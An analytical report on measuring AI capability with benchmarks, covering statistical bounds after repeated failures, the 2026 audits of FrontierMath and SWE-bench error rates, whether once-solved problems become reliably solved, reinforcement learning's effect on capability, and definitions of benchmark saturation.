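If every attempt at a problem has failed, the success rate may still be above zero. For more than about 30 failures, dividing 3 by the number of failures gives a close estimate of the highest success rate that would still produce such a streak at least one time in 20.

| Failures in a row | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 32 | 8.9% |
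| 132 | 2.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Three failures are weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem, because a model that solves it half the time will still fail all three attempts one time in eight.

The row for 132 failures applies to the ten problems that Greg Burnham of Epoch AI retested. GPT-5 had failed each of them 32 times, and it failed another 100 times in the retest. The bound of 2.2% is slightly too low because Burnham drew the ten at random from problems that GPT-5 had failed in all of the first 32 attempts. Counting only the 100 new attempts gives a bound of 3.0%.

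A model can fail 132 times on a problem that Burnham would call within reach. His ten-step example takes about 709 attempts for an even chance of at least one success, so 132 attempts would all fail 88% of the time. More failures lower the upper bound on the solve rate but never bring it to zero, so they can't distinguish a problem the model can't solve from one it solves very rarely.

The experiment is more informative about the unsolved problems as a group. If GPT-5 could have solved most of them with another 100 attempts each, a random ten would almost certainly have included one it could solve. Burnham concludes that there was no "gold mine" of such problems. But ten is a small sample. If 31 of the 125 had been solvable this way, a random ten would still have included none of them about one time in 20, and solving those 31 would have taken GPT-5 from 46% of the benchmark to 57%. Burnham's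 estimate that GPT-5 would level off below 50% is therefore based mainly on the model's shrinking gains from each doubling of attempts.

These bounds apply only to GPT-5 with the tools and budget it had. Failures by different models can't be pooled as if they were repeated attempts by one model, and a hundred failures by weak models are little evidence about what a strong one can solve.

### Failures caused by the test conditions

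Some attempts fail because they reach a token limit before the model can finish. Models increasingly hit FrontierMath's limit in 2025, so Epoch AI raised it tenfold that November. Extra attempts don't help in these cases. If a model needs 150,000 tokens to solve a problem, it will fail every time under a 100,000-token limit, and its results will look the same as those of a model that can't make any progress.

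Technical faults also cause failures. When Epoch AI tested Gemini 3 Pro, ten of its 290 attempts on the main set kept breaking off because of errors in the connection to Google's servers. After at least ten retries each, Epoch AI marked them as incorrect. The model scored 38%, so it would probably have solved about four of the ten. Faults affected a larger share of Grok 4's attempts on Tier 4, where eight of 48 hit network errors or timeouts. The evaluation was urgent, so Epoch AI sent those attempts straight to the grader, which generally marked them as incorrect. Grok 4 scored 2%, or one problem.

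Timeouts also disrupted the test of GPT-5.2 Pro, so Epoch AI entered the Tier 4 problems by hand on the ChatGPT website. According to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, the model solved 15 of the 48 problems, including four that no model had solved before. If Epoch AI had recorded the timeouts as failures, those four would have stayed on the unsolved list until another run solved them.

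Evaluators can often recognize these cases by checking how the failed attempts ended. An attempt that hit the token limit or a network error is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability. An answer marked wrong is stronger evidence, provided the grading was correct.

### Correct answers marked as wrong

In January 2026, Epoch AI found faults in two Tier 4 problems. One had a defective grader. Epoch AI regraded the old submissions and found that GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2 had already solved the problem. The other had an error in its statement, which made the old answers useless, so Epoch AI corrected the statement and gave the problem again to every model that had scored over 10% on Tier 4. GPT-5.2 Pro and one other version of GPT-5.2 solved it.

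At the same time, Epoch AI corrected the statement of one of the public sample problems. Several models had been giving 281718171540, which was the right answer to the problem as written, but the author had meant to ask something else. Models that can't solve a problem tend to give different wrong answers or none at all, and they are very unlikely to guess the same twelve-digit number. If several models agree on an answer that isn't in the key, either they have all made the same mistake or something is wrong with the problem.

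### How faulty problems collect among the unsolved

Suppose 30 of a benchmark's 300 problems are faulty, so the grader rejects every correct answer to them. As models improve, they solve more of the other 270, but the faulty problems stay unsolved and make up a growing share of those that remain.

| Problems solved | Problems unsolved | Faulty share of the unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 10% |
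| 90 | 210 | 14% |
| 150 | 150 | 20% |
| 240 | 60 | 50% |
| 270 | 30 | 100% |

An error rate that hardly matters when a benchmark is new can therefore account for many of the failures later. When models have solved 240 of the problems, half of the remaining 60 will mislead anyone who studies them to find out what AI still can't do. A failure by a strong model is also better evidence of a fault in the problem than a failure by a weak one, because the strong model would have solved most sound problems.

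The table assumes that no model ever gets credit for a faulty problem. In practice, some faulty problems might count as solved because a model guessed what the author meant to ask or made the same mistake as the author.

### The 2026 audit of FrontierMath

Until 2026, the best estimate of FrontierMath's error rate was one in 20, from Epoch AI's second reviews. On May 11, 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid and promised corrected scores after a thorough human review.

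The corrected benchmark came out on June 12. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives these totals.

| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main set (Tiers 1 to 3) | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

The final figure is higher than the third that Epoch AI announced in May, so the human review did more than remove false alarms. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical". In *FrontierMath Was Supposed to Be the Wall*, the blogger abvx gives examples, including lost minus signs, counts that were off by one, and correct mathematics copied wrongly into the checking code, and adds that GPT-5.5 reportedly found many of the errors. This account is second-hand but plausible, because one wrong sign is enough to change a final answer.

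The examples also suggest why human reviewers had found so few errors. A reviewer who reads the author's solution and finds the argument convincing can easily miss a slip in the last line. A strong model can solve the problem from scratch many times and compare its answers with the key, which few mathematicians would have time to do for 350 problems.

### The same models before and after

Epoch AI reported that scores on the corrected benchmark were "higher across the board", while the ranking of the models stayed similar. How much a model gained depended greatly on how good it was.

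GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 private Tier 4 problems when Epoch AI ran it on the original version in 2025. On the corrected version, which has 41 private problems, Epoch AI recorded a score of 19.5%, or eight problems. The other two rows of the table are less certain because they come from Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consulting firm's collection of scores from several leaderboards and news reports. The problem counts in those rows are calculated from the percentages.

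| Tier 4 | Original version | Corrected version | Failures before | Failures after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 6 of 48 (13%) | 8 of 41 (20%) | 42 | 33 |
| GPT-5.5 | 17 of 48 (35%) | 29 of 40 (73%) | 31 | 11 |
| Google's AI co-mathematician | 23 of 48 (48%) | 31 of 41 (76%) | 25 | 10 |

Faulty problems explain few of GPT-5 Pro's failures. It still failed 33 problems after the correction, and it had already gained one of its two extra successes from the January regrading. For GPT-5.5, the correction removed nearly two thirds of the failures. This fits the 300-problem example, in which faults in the test account for a larger share of a better model's failures.

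However, the correction can't easily account for all of GPT-5.5's increase. Removing seven problems that it had failed raises its score from 35% to 41%. It needed 12 more successes to reach 29, so for the corrections alone to explain the rest, it would have had to solve all 12 Tier 4 problems that Epoch AI corrected. It had solved at most 17 of the 29 or so that Epoch AI left unchanged. Luck probably contributed, since the standard error of a single run on about 40 problems is around 7 percentage points. The two runs may also have used different settings. The comparison for Google's system is known to have this problem, because the system made its original attempt without the computing limits that applied to other models.

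### What the audit does to the October 2025 estimate

Burnham had set aside 10% of the problems in the main set as faulty, which left 20% that he considered sound but too hard for models. The audit put the faulty share at 43%, which is as large as the entire share that models had not yet solved.

The number of faulty problems is even closer to the number unsolved. The audit found 128 faulty problems in the main set, including at least 118 of the 290 private ones that Burnham studied, and 125 of those 290 were unsolved. If no model had ever received credit for a faulty problem, at most seven sound problems would have been unsolved in October 2025, and the share out of reach would fall from 20% to about 2%. GPT-5's 134 solved problems would be about 80% of the sound ones, and its curve would have flattened largely because there was little left to solve.

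That is the extreme case. For every faulty problem that a model had been credited with solving, one more sound problem must have been unsolved, and the totals don't show how often this happened. When Epoch AI tested GPT-5.4 on Tier 4, 28 of the 48 private problems had never been solved. The later audit found only 19 faulty problems in the whole tier, so at least nine of the unsolved problems were sound. These must have been unsolved because they were too hard for the models or because success was too rare. Later models solved them. GPT-6 Astra solved the last one in September 2026, according to a Chinese news article, 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

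Based on the published totals for the main set, anywhere from almost none to all of the 30% of problems above Burnham's 70% ceiling could be free of critical errors and still unsolved. The lower part of that range seems more likely, because a critical error would usually have prevented a success. Rerunning the October models on the corrected problems would give a much better estimate.

After the audit, 57% is still the share of problems on which the original graders accepted an answer. It is no longer a good measure of how much of the mathematics models could solve, because on so many of the problems counted, a model could be marked wrong for a correct answer.

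### Audits of software benchmarks

OpenAI investigated SWE-bench Verified after progress on it slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. The benchmark's tasks had already been screened once. In 2024, three experts reviewed each of 1,699 software-repair tasks from an older benchmark, and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, limited to 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers examined each task.

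They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests loaded a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the task description, so a program that did the same job with a different function name failed. In another 26, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. One description covered a single bug in a mathematics library, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three bugs. The remaining seven tasks had other faults.

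Those 82 tasks are 16% of the benchmark. If all of them were impossible, scores would level off at about 84%, not far above the 80.9% the best model had reached. The 59.4% is weak evidence about the other 362 tasks, since OpenAI chose the 138 because a model had trouble with them, and faults are concentrated in such tasks.

But models did solve some of the faulty tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, which involved the software Django, the tests required a new parameter called "edit_only" that the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included a note that this parameter might have been added around Django 4.1. The tasks come from public code, and the model had evidently learned about the change in training. On a task like this, a first success after many failures is a sign that the model was trained on the answer, and the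 share of tasks ever solved rises without any gain in ability.

OpenAI at first recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, where the best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It withdrew that advice after auditing this benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes two separate reviews of 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged as suspicious. In the first, AI agents ran tests and inspected the code for each task, and a researcher made the final decision, classing 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the public tasks. In the second, five engineers reviewed each task and classed 249 as broken, or 34.1%.

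Models don't fail all of the broken tasks. If the best model passed 80.3% of the benchmark and at least 27.4% was broken, then it passed broken tasks making up at least 7.7% of the benchmark. Using the engineers' count of broken tasks, that minimum rises to 14.4%. Some broken tasks had tests that checked too little, so an incomplete repair could pass. This was the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the AI-assisted review. Both figures are smaller than the corresponding minimums, so the model must also have passed some tasks that were broken in other ways, perhaps by guessing what the tests required or by remembering the original code.

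Epoch AI has since begun to audit AI benchmarks more generally. Stewart (2026) announced its Benchmark Reviews that October in *The Epoch Brief*, describing them as a consistent source of information on benchmark quality.

### Can an audit raise scores unfairly?

An audit that starts from the problems models fail will mostly find errors that lowered their scores. Suppose a model truly solves 60 of 100 problems, but the grader rejects correct answers on ten of the 100 and accepts wrong answers on five others. If these 15 problems are about as hard as the rest, the model loses six points on the ten and gains two on the five, so it scores 56%. An auditor who rechecks only the failures will restore the six points but leave the two the model didn't earn, which raises the score to 62%, two points too high.

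The objection matters most for software benchmarks, where graders make both kinds of error. OpenAI's review of SWE-bench Verified was selective in this way, but the company used it to argue for abandoning the benchmark and did not publish higher scores. OpenAI's review of SWE-Bench Pro also looked for tests that were too easy to pass.

Answers to FrontierMath problems are hard to guess, so wrong answers should seldom earn credit. A model can match an incorrect answer key only by a lucky guess or by making the same mistake as the problem's writer. Nearly all the errors must therefore have lowered scores, and a fair audit of every problem would also have raised scores. The May notice also described a review of Tiers 1 to 4, not just of the problems that models had failed.

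The smaller correction in January was less even-handed, because Epoch AI gave the repaired problem only to models that had already scored over 10%. A model at 8% could not gain from it. The tier has 48 problems, so solving one more raises a score by about two percentage points, which is too little to change the overall picture but could change the order of two models with close scores.

A more serious worry is that the reviewer may resemble the models under test. If GPT-5.5 did flag many of the errors, it would have been most likely to flag problems where its own answer disagreed with the key. A human reviewer who trusted the model too much could then have replaced a correct key with GPT-5.5's mistake, giving that model and related ones an advantage. The first results don't suggest that this happened often. Rankings stayed similar, and the leader in June was another company's model, Anthropic's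 Claude Fable 5, which scored 87% on the main set and 88% on Tier 4, according to Epoch AI.

By the end of September, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had scored 100% on the private Tier 4 problems in a run by Epoch AI. If an answer key still rejected the correct answer, the model would almost certainly have lost a point, so few such keys can remain. The result is weaker evidence against errors that OpenAI's models share with the key. Mathematicians could look for those errors by solving a random sample of the corrected problems again without seeing the key or any model's answer.

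## Do problems solved once come to be solved reliably?

Greg Burnham of Epoch AI expected later models to be more likely to solve a problem reliably if an earlier model had solved it even once. Epoch AI has tested many new models since October 2025, so we can now check this. The best evidence comes from Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, because Epoch AI announced how many of the problems the leading models solved had never been solved by any model before.

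### First solutions and repeats on Tier 4

When Epoch AI released Tier 4 in July 2025, models had solved only three of its problems, using assumptions that were correct but poorly justified, according to the Chinese outlet 量子位. By October, models had solved eight of the 48 private problems. Epoch AI then tested three systems that use a lot of computation per answer. Between them, they solved all eight again, and GPT-5 Pro solved a ninth in both of its runs.

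The table divides the successes of four systems into first solutions and repeats, which are successes on problems that some earlier run had already solved. All figures are for the 48 private problems in the original version of Tier 4.

| Date | System | Problems solved | Repeats | First solutions | Ever solved by any model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro, two runs combined | 8 | 7 | 1 | 9 |
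| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 15 | 11 | 4 | 17 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 18 | 17 | 1 | 20 |
| Between March and June 2026 | Google's AI co-mathematician | 23 | 20 | 3 | at least 23 |

The number of problems ever solved also rose between these tests, and had reached 13 by the time Epoch AI ran GPT-5.2 Pro. The March total of 20 includes one problem that GPT-5.4 solved at a lower setting in one of ten extra runs, and one that another run must have solved since January. The last row is less certain because it combines Digital Applied's score for Google's system with a statement by Tandemly, a research-summary site, that three of the problems were new.

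Models did far better on problems that had been solved before. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of the 13 of these (85%) but only four of the other 35 (11%). GPT-5.4 Pro solved 17 of 18 (94%) but only one of the other 30 (3%). Faulty problems exaggerate this contrast, since many of them were probably among the unsolved. But even if all 19 faulty problems that the June audit found in Tier 4 had been unsolved in January, GPT-5.2 Pro would have solved only four of the remaining 16 (25%).

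A single run can't show how reliably a model solves any one problem, but it gives an estimate of the average success rate across a group of problems. For GPT-5.4 Pro on the 18 previously solved problems, the 95% confidence interval for that average runs from about 73% to nearly 100%.

Some of these problems had been solved more than once, however. Several models had probably solved the easier ones many times, but Epoch AI's announcements don't give the number of successes for each problem. The results are therefore strong evidence that problems solved before tend to be solved again, but weaker evidence about a problem solved exactly once in a hundred attempts.

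Some of the first solutions also passed further checks. After GPT-5.2 Pro solved a problem by the topologist Joel Hass, he suggested a harder version, and the model solved that too. It solved 10 of the 20 problems that Epoch AI had withheld from OpenAI, but only 5 of the 28 that OpenAI had access to, so prior access can't explain its score.

A repeated solution may also reproduce an earlier shortcut. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 had each solved a different problem by Jay Pantone, who works on counting problems, and GPT-5.2 Pro solved both again. Pantone considered the solutions valid but said that they used numerical shortcuts he had not intended.

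### How much of each gain was new?

Before GPT-5.2 Pro, the record on Tier 4 was nine problems (19%). GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15, including four that no model had solved before, so its net gain on previously solved problems was only two. By the same calculation, GPT-5.4 Pro added one first solution and a net two previously solved problems, and Google's system added three first solutions and a net two previously solved problems. First solutions therefore account for eight of the 14 problems by which the score rose from nine to 23.

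The ever-solved share was too low a forecast of later scores. It was 19% in October, and GPT-5.2 Pro scored 31% in January. The share was 35% after that run, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% in March. The share then rose to 42%, and Google's system scored 48%. Each time, a single run passed the previous share within a few months because models were solving new problems as well as repeating old ones.

How many solutions count as first solutions rather than repeats also depends on the starting date. At least nine of GPT-5.4 Pro's 18 solutions were new relative to the nine problems listed as solved in October, but only one was new relative to the list just before its own run.

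Some of the improvement came from the way models were used. Tandemly reports that Google's system was built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 19% on its own. The system runs several lines of work in parallel and has a reviewer agent look for flaws in the results. This raised the score by 29 percentage points with the same model, although the system also ran without the computing limits that applied to others. According to Epoch AI, ten runs of GPT-5.4 at its "xhigh" setting solved 38% of Tier 4 at least once, the same share as the more expensive GPT-5.4 Pro solved in one run, though the two sets of problems were not identical.

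### The main set and the corrected benchmark

On FrontierMath's main set, the best single-run score rose from 29% in October 2025 to 38% with Gemini 3 Pro and 50% with GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026. GPT-5.4 Pro solved about 145 problems, fewer than the 165 that models had solved at least once by October. The whole gain since October could therefore have come from solving those 165 more reliably, but Epoch AI did not report how many of the 145 were among them. Judging by the June audit, many of the other 125 problems were probably faulty, which makes it more likely that a high proportion of the 145 had been solved before.

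Burnham's forecast has therefore held up better on the main set than on Tier 4, where scores overtook the October total by January. This may be because the main set's October total came from 127 runs and already included most of the sound problems. Tier 4 was harder and newer, so its October total left out many problems that slightly better models could solve.

Claude Fable 5 scored 87% in June 2026, above the 70% that Epoch AI had projected for the first half of the year, but that score was on the corrected benchmark. **Scores on the original and corrected versions cannot be compared directly**, because the correction alone could raise a model's score. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* compares Fable 5's 88% on Tier 4 with a score below 10% for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in early 2026. Anthropic's models did improve a great deal, but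 the earlier score predates the correction, so the difference does not measure the improvement.

On the corrected Tier 4, 量子位 lists 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 90.2% for Claude Fable 5 and 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra, though the Astra figure is OpenAI's own. Fable 5's score is one problem higher than the 88% Epoch AI published in June. Astra's score corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems. In September, Astra also solved the only one that no model had solved before, so every problem had been solved at least once, but no single run had yet solved them all.

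The last problem was also by Pantone, who said that Astra's solution was close to his own. The next model, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 100% in a single run by the end of the month, so it must have solved this problem too, within weeks of Astra's first solution.

### Competition problems that models solved on some attempts

Epoch AI studied the same question using mathematics competitions from 2025, sorting the problems by difficulty on a ten-point scale. Most of the results came from MathArena, which gives models several attempts at each problem. Models scored above 95% at levels 2 to 5. On the four problems at level 6, GPT-5 averaged 69%, but it solved each one at least once in four attempts. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 was able to solve these problems but could not yet do so reliably.

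Four problems is a very small sample, so Epoch AI also looked at the 15 harder problems from HMMT, a student-run competition. GPT-5 averaged 78% and solved 14 of them at least once. GPT-5-mini, a smaller model, solved the remaining one.

The level-7 results are a small test of whether problems solved once come to be solved reliably. Models on MathArena had solved all five problems at this level at least once, though not every time. Unreleased models from several companies then reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and each solved all three level-7 problems in its only attempt. A model with a 67% success rate on each problem would solve all three about 30% of the time, so one perfect result would be weak evidence of greater reliability. Perfect results from several models are better evidence that those models had become more reliable.

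No model had solved either of the two level-9 problems in the data. Epoch AI also gave the public version of Google's Deep Think ten attempts at each of two 2024 Olympiad problems, rated 8 and 9, and it failed every time. The unreleased models had solved both level-8 problems at the 2025 Olympiad, so one model's success on some problems at a level does not mean that a weaker public model can solve another at that level.

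### How training can make a rare solution common

Reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded responses more likely, is a plausible explanation for these patterns. In a common version called GRPO, the model makes several attempts at each practice problem, and training favors those that score above their average. If all the attempts fail, they get the same score, and the model learns nothing from that problem about how to succeed.

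A model can therefore start learning from an occasional success. With eight attempts per group, a model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 34% chance of at least one success. If it solves the problem once in a thousand attempts, that chance is only 0.8%. As the model succeeds more often, more groups contain a success, which can speed up learning.

When a benchmark is private, as FrontierMath is, developers train models on other problems. A rare solution to a FrontierMath problem therefore becomes common only if that training strengthens the methods the solution uses. This may not happen if the solution depends on an unusual idea.

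Training can even make some solutions rarer. Suppose method A solves 70% of a benchmark's problems and method B solves the other 30%. The original model tries A 80% of the time and B 20%. After training, it tries A 99.9% of the time, because A usually works.

| | One attempt | At least once in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 62% | over 99.9% |
| Trained model | 70% | 71% |

The trained model is better for someone with one attempt, but it now rarely uses the method that solves the remaining problems. The share of problems ever solved would also be lower if nobody had tested the original model.

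### Does training add new abilities?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) found this kind of crossover in real models, with the base models overtaking the versions trained from them when both were given many attempts. They concluded that reinforcement learning had made existing solutions more frequent without adding new ones. If so, this kind of training can't extend beyond the problems that the base model can solve at least once, and first solutions must come from better base models or new tools.

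One reply is that the training had been too short. In *ProRL*, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for much longer and on a wider range of tasks, and reported gains even on problems where the base model failed on every attempt. Another reply, from Wen and colleagues, is that many of the base models' late successes rested on flawed reasoning.

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, asked whether the answer is different for models that use tools. They measured PASS@(k,T), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt is allowed at most T rounds of interaction, and varied both k and T.

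The second limit matters because more attempts can't always replace a longer one. To find the nationality of a film's director, an agent may have to search for the film and then for the director. If it can search only once per attempt, starting again doesn't help unless it already knows or correctly guesses one of the answers.

Zhai and colleagues trained one copy of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, by reinforcement learning on 200 search questions, and trained another to imitate worked examples for the same questions. They then tested each version on three kinds of problems, with 100 problems of each kind and 64 attempts per problem. Each attempt at a search question could use up to five searches.

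| Problems solved at least once | Original model | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, without search | 84 | 84 | 89 |
| Questions needing two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 85 |
| Questions where the second search depends on the first | 77 | 81 | 73 |

On the dependent searches, the original model was slightly better with one attempt, at 36.3% against 33.5%. The model trained by reinforcement learning moved ahead at around four attempts and led by four points at 64 attempts. This is the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found, and Zhai and colleagues interpret it as an expansion of what the model can do.

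The evidence for this is thin. The trained model solved five questions that the original never did, and the original solved one that the trained model never did. If either model had been equally likely to be the one that solved each of these six questions, a split at least this uneven would happen 22% of the time. Across both kinds of search question, the split was ten to two, and one at least that uneven would happen only about 4% of the time. But such differences can arise easily. In mathematics, both models solved 84 problems, yet each solved three that the other did not.

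After 64 failures on a question, the original model's success rate could still be as high as 4.6%. If training raised the rate from 0.1% to 5%, the chance of solving the question at least once in 64 attempts would rise from 6% to 96%, and the improved reliability would look like a new ability.

Zhai and colleagues' explanation fits this. They found that reinforcement learning mostly shifted probability towards strategies that the original model already used, especially ways of combining the information it had retrieved. Both versions stopped gaining much after two searches, so training had not taught the model to make longer chains of searches. In 64 attempts at a question, the model trained by imitation tried about 15 different sequences of searches on average, compared with 40 for the original and 46 for the model trained by reinforcement learning. That loss of variety may explain why it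 solved fewer of the dependent questions.

Much of the dispute is therefore about how rare a success must be before it counts as impossible. A rise from 0.1% to 5% is practically a new ability for someone who can make only ten attempts, but a gain in reliability for a researcher asking what the original model could ever have produced. The disagreement matters more when a model's success rate starts so low that training almost never produces a first success. Zhai and colleagues' experiment cannot show what happens in that case, because it used one small model and a search tool limited to ten paragraphs per question.

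### How good has the forecast been?

On Tier 4, the list of problems already solved has been a good guide to which problems later models would solve. If an earlier solution had made no difference, about four of GPT-5.2 Pro's 15 successes would have been on problems solved before, but 11 were. For GPT-5.4 Pro, the expected number would have been about seven, and the actual number was 17. The share of problems ever solved was a much less useful guide to how high scores would go, because it did not show how quickly models would solve problems that none had solved before.

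Problems solved early tend to be solved later as well, partly because some problems are easier than others for all models. This is enough for a forecast, but it doesn't show that a single success tells us much about a problem. A problem solved once in a hundred attempts may still be closer in difficulty to the unsolved problems than to those that models solve half the time.

A better test would begin with corrected problems and a full record of attempts. Evaluators would pick problems that the current best model had solved exactly once in, say, 100 attempts, and a second group that it had failed all 100 times under the same conditions. They would then give the next model ten attempts at every problem in both groups, with the same tools and budget. If it did no better on the first group than on the second, the forecast would have failed for the problems that make the share ever solved higher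 than the average score. The forecast would also fail if the problems in the first group stayed at one success in a hundred through several generations of models while average scores kept rising.

Repeated failures by the original model would not be evidence against the forecast, since a model with a 1% success rate should usually fail the next ten attempts. One later success would not confirm it either, because the forecast is that models will come to solve the problem regularly. Tier 4 can no longer be used to test the best models this way, because it has no unsolved problems left for the second group.

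## When is a benchmark saturated?

Since GPT-6.1 Sol scored 100% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, that test can't measure further progress by the best models. But it can still rank slightly weaker models, which scored from 83% to 98%. Whether Tier 4 counts as saturated depends on the definition, and evaluators use several.

### Four definitions in use

Akhtar and colleagues reject matching human scores as the standard for saturation, partly because models can pass humans on a benchmark and still have room to improve, and partly because many benchmarks have no reliable human score. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, experts with PhDs score 65%, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*. The five best models in the data that Akhtar and colleagues collected scored between 83% and 88%. The human standard makes even less sense for tasks such as speeding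 up a program, where Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) points out that models can keep improving after they reach the human baseline.

GPQA Diamond is now also saturated in the sense that scores are nearing 100%. GPT-6 Astra has scored 96.3%, and Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models, according to its *GPQA Diamond* page. The top three scores on that page, from 94.70% to 95.45%, are only one and a half questions apart.

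A benchmark may be saturated when models score close to the ceiling set by its faulty problems. The faulty tasks that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified would put that ceiling at about 84%. Evaluators rarely know the ceiling exactly, and models can exceed the estimate. On SWE-Bench Pro, the best model did so by passing tasks that OpenAI considered broken.

A problem that no model solves may still be sound. *MMGist* (2026) tested 12 models on 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks that combine images and text. No model solved 695 of them, and a manual check found defects in 27.8% of those. That is about 193 questions, or less than 1% of the total, so these defects would hardly lower the highest achievable score.

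A benchmark can stop being able to tell the best models apart at any score. If the best models are tied well below the test's ceiling, Akhtar and colleagues call the benchmark stagnated rather than saturated. A new kind of model may break such a tie, as models trained to reason at length have done on some older tests.

### An index of saturation

Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation by comparing the best model's score, s₁, with the fifth-best model's, s₅. They divide the gap by its standard error, which is roughly how much the gap would vary by chance if the test used a different sample of problems:

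R = (s₁ − s₅) / √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / m]

The index is exp(−R²). It is 1 when the two scores are equal and approaches 0 as the gap between them grows relative to its standard error. Akhtar and colleagues label values of at least 0.9 "very high" saturation, 0.7 to 0.9 "high", 0.3 to 0.7 "moderate", 0.01 to 0.3 "low", and anything smaller "very low".

Normally m would be the number of problems, n. Akhtar and colleagues use √n instead, because some of their benchmarks have hundreds of thousands of questions and would otherwise almost always get a very low index. This choice matters a lot. Suppose the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 90% on 300 problems.

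| Sample size in the formula | Standard error of the gap | R | Index | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √300, or about 17 | 8.9 points | 0.56 | 0.73 | high |
| 300 | 2.1 points | 2.34 | 0.004 | very low |

The gap between these two models is more than twice its standard error, so they differ by the usual statistical standard. The benchmark gets a "high" label only because the formula treats its 300 problems as 17.

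The sensitivity analysis by Akhtar and colleagues shows the same weakness across their whole sample. Replacing √n with n hardly changes the order of the benchmarks (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18.3% keep the same label. Comparing the best model with the third-best instead of the fifth-best changes about half the labels. Akhtar and colleagues note that most benchmarks move only to a neighboring label. The index is therefore reasonable for judging which of two benchmarks is more saturated, but it is weak evidence that a particular benchmark is saturated.

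Using the full number of problems can still give a misleading index. On MATH-500, the top five models score between 98.2% and 99.2%, and the published index is 0.92. With all 500 problems in the formula, the index would fall to 0.14, or "low", even though the models are nearly perfect and the one-point gap could easily be chance.

The index also leaves out half of the definition. It treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so in practice it measures how closely the best models are tied. LiveBench, a regularly updated test of several skills, gets an index of 0.99, higher than MATH-500's, although its best models score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues themselves describe LiveBench as a case of stagnation.

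### Which benchmarks saturate?

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29. That count depends on how the saturation levels are defined, so the paper's comparisons between kinds of benchmarks are more informative.

Age and test size were the strongest predictors of saturation. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. This trend was not statistically significant by itself, but age was one of the most consistent predictors when the researchers analyzed all the factors together. Larger tests had lower saturation, partly because a larger n reduces the standard error in the formula, which lowers the index. Large tests do detect smaller differences, but the correlation adds little evidence for this.

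The study found no sign that keeping test questions private delays saturation, and Akhtar and colleagues advise against relying on secrecy alone. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study can't rule out a substantial benefit. If half of all public benchmarks were saturated but only a quarter of private ones, a sample of four private benchmarks would still include at least two saturated ones about 26% of the time, and privacy would look useless.

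The evidence on answer formats is better, because the sample had 28 benchmarks with fixed answer choices and 31 with open-ended answers. The two groups were similarly saturated. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of comparable age. Multilingual benchmarks also seemed to last longer than English-only ones, but they were 16 months younger on average, which explains much of the difference.

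### A tie with tasks left to solve

All models attempt the same problems, but the index treats two models' scores as if they came from separate sets. Evaluators can compare two models more precisely by looking only at the problems that exactly one of them solved.

*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) applied this method to the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. The two best entries each solved 396 of the 500 tasks. The top ten all solved the same 285 tasks and all failed the same 51, so only the other 164 could help rank them. In the top thirty, the test could not separate any entry from the one directly below it.

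Among all 134 entries, however, 94% of the tasks separated some systems from others. SWE-bench Verified can still distinguish a strong system from a mediocre one, even though it can't rank the leaders. A developer choosing between two small models may find a benchmark useful long after the leading laboratories have stopped using it.

In a slightly later analysis, *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) also found the top ten tied, with scores from 76% to 80%. In September 2024, the top ten's scores had spanned 19 points and formed three distinguishable groups. They argue that the tie does not mean scores have reached a ceiling, because the top ten together solve 91% of the tasks.

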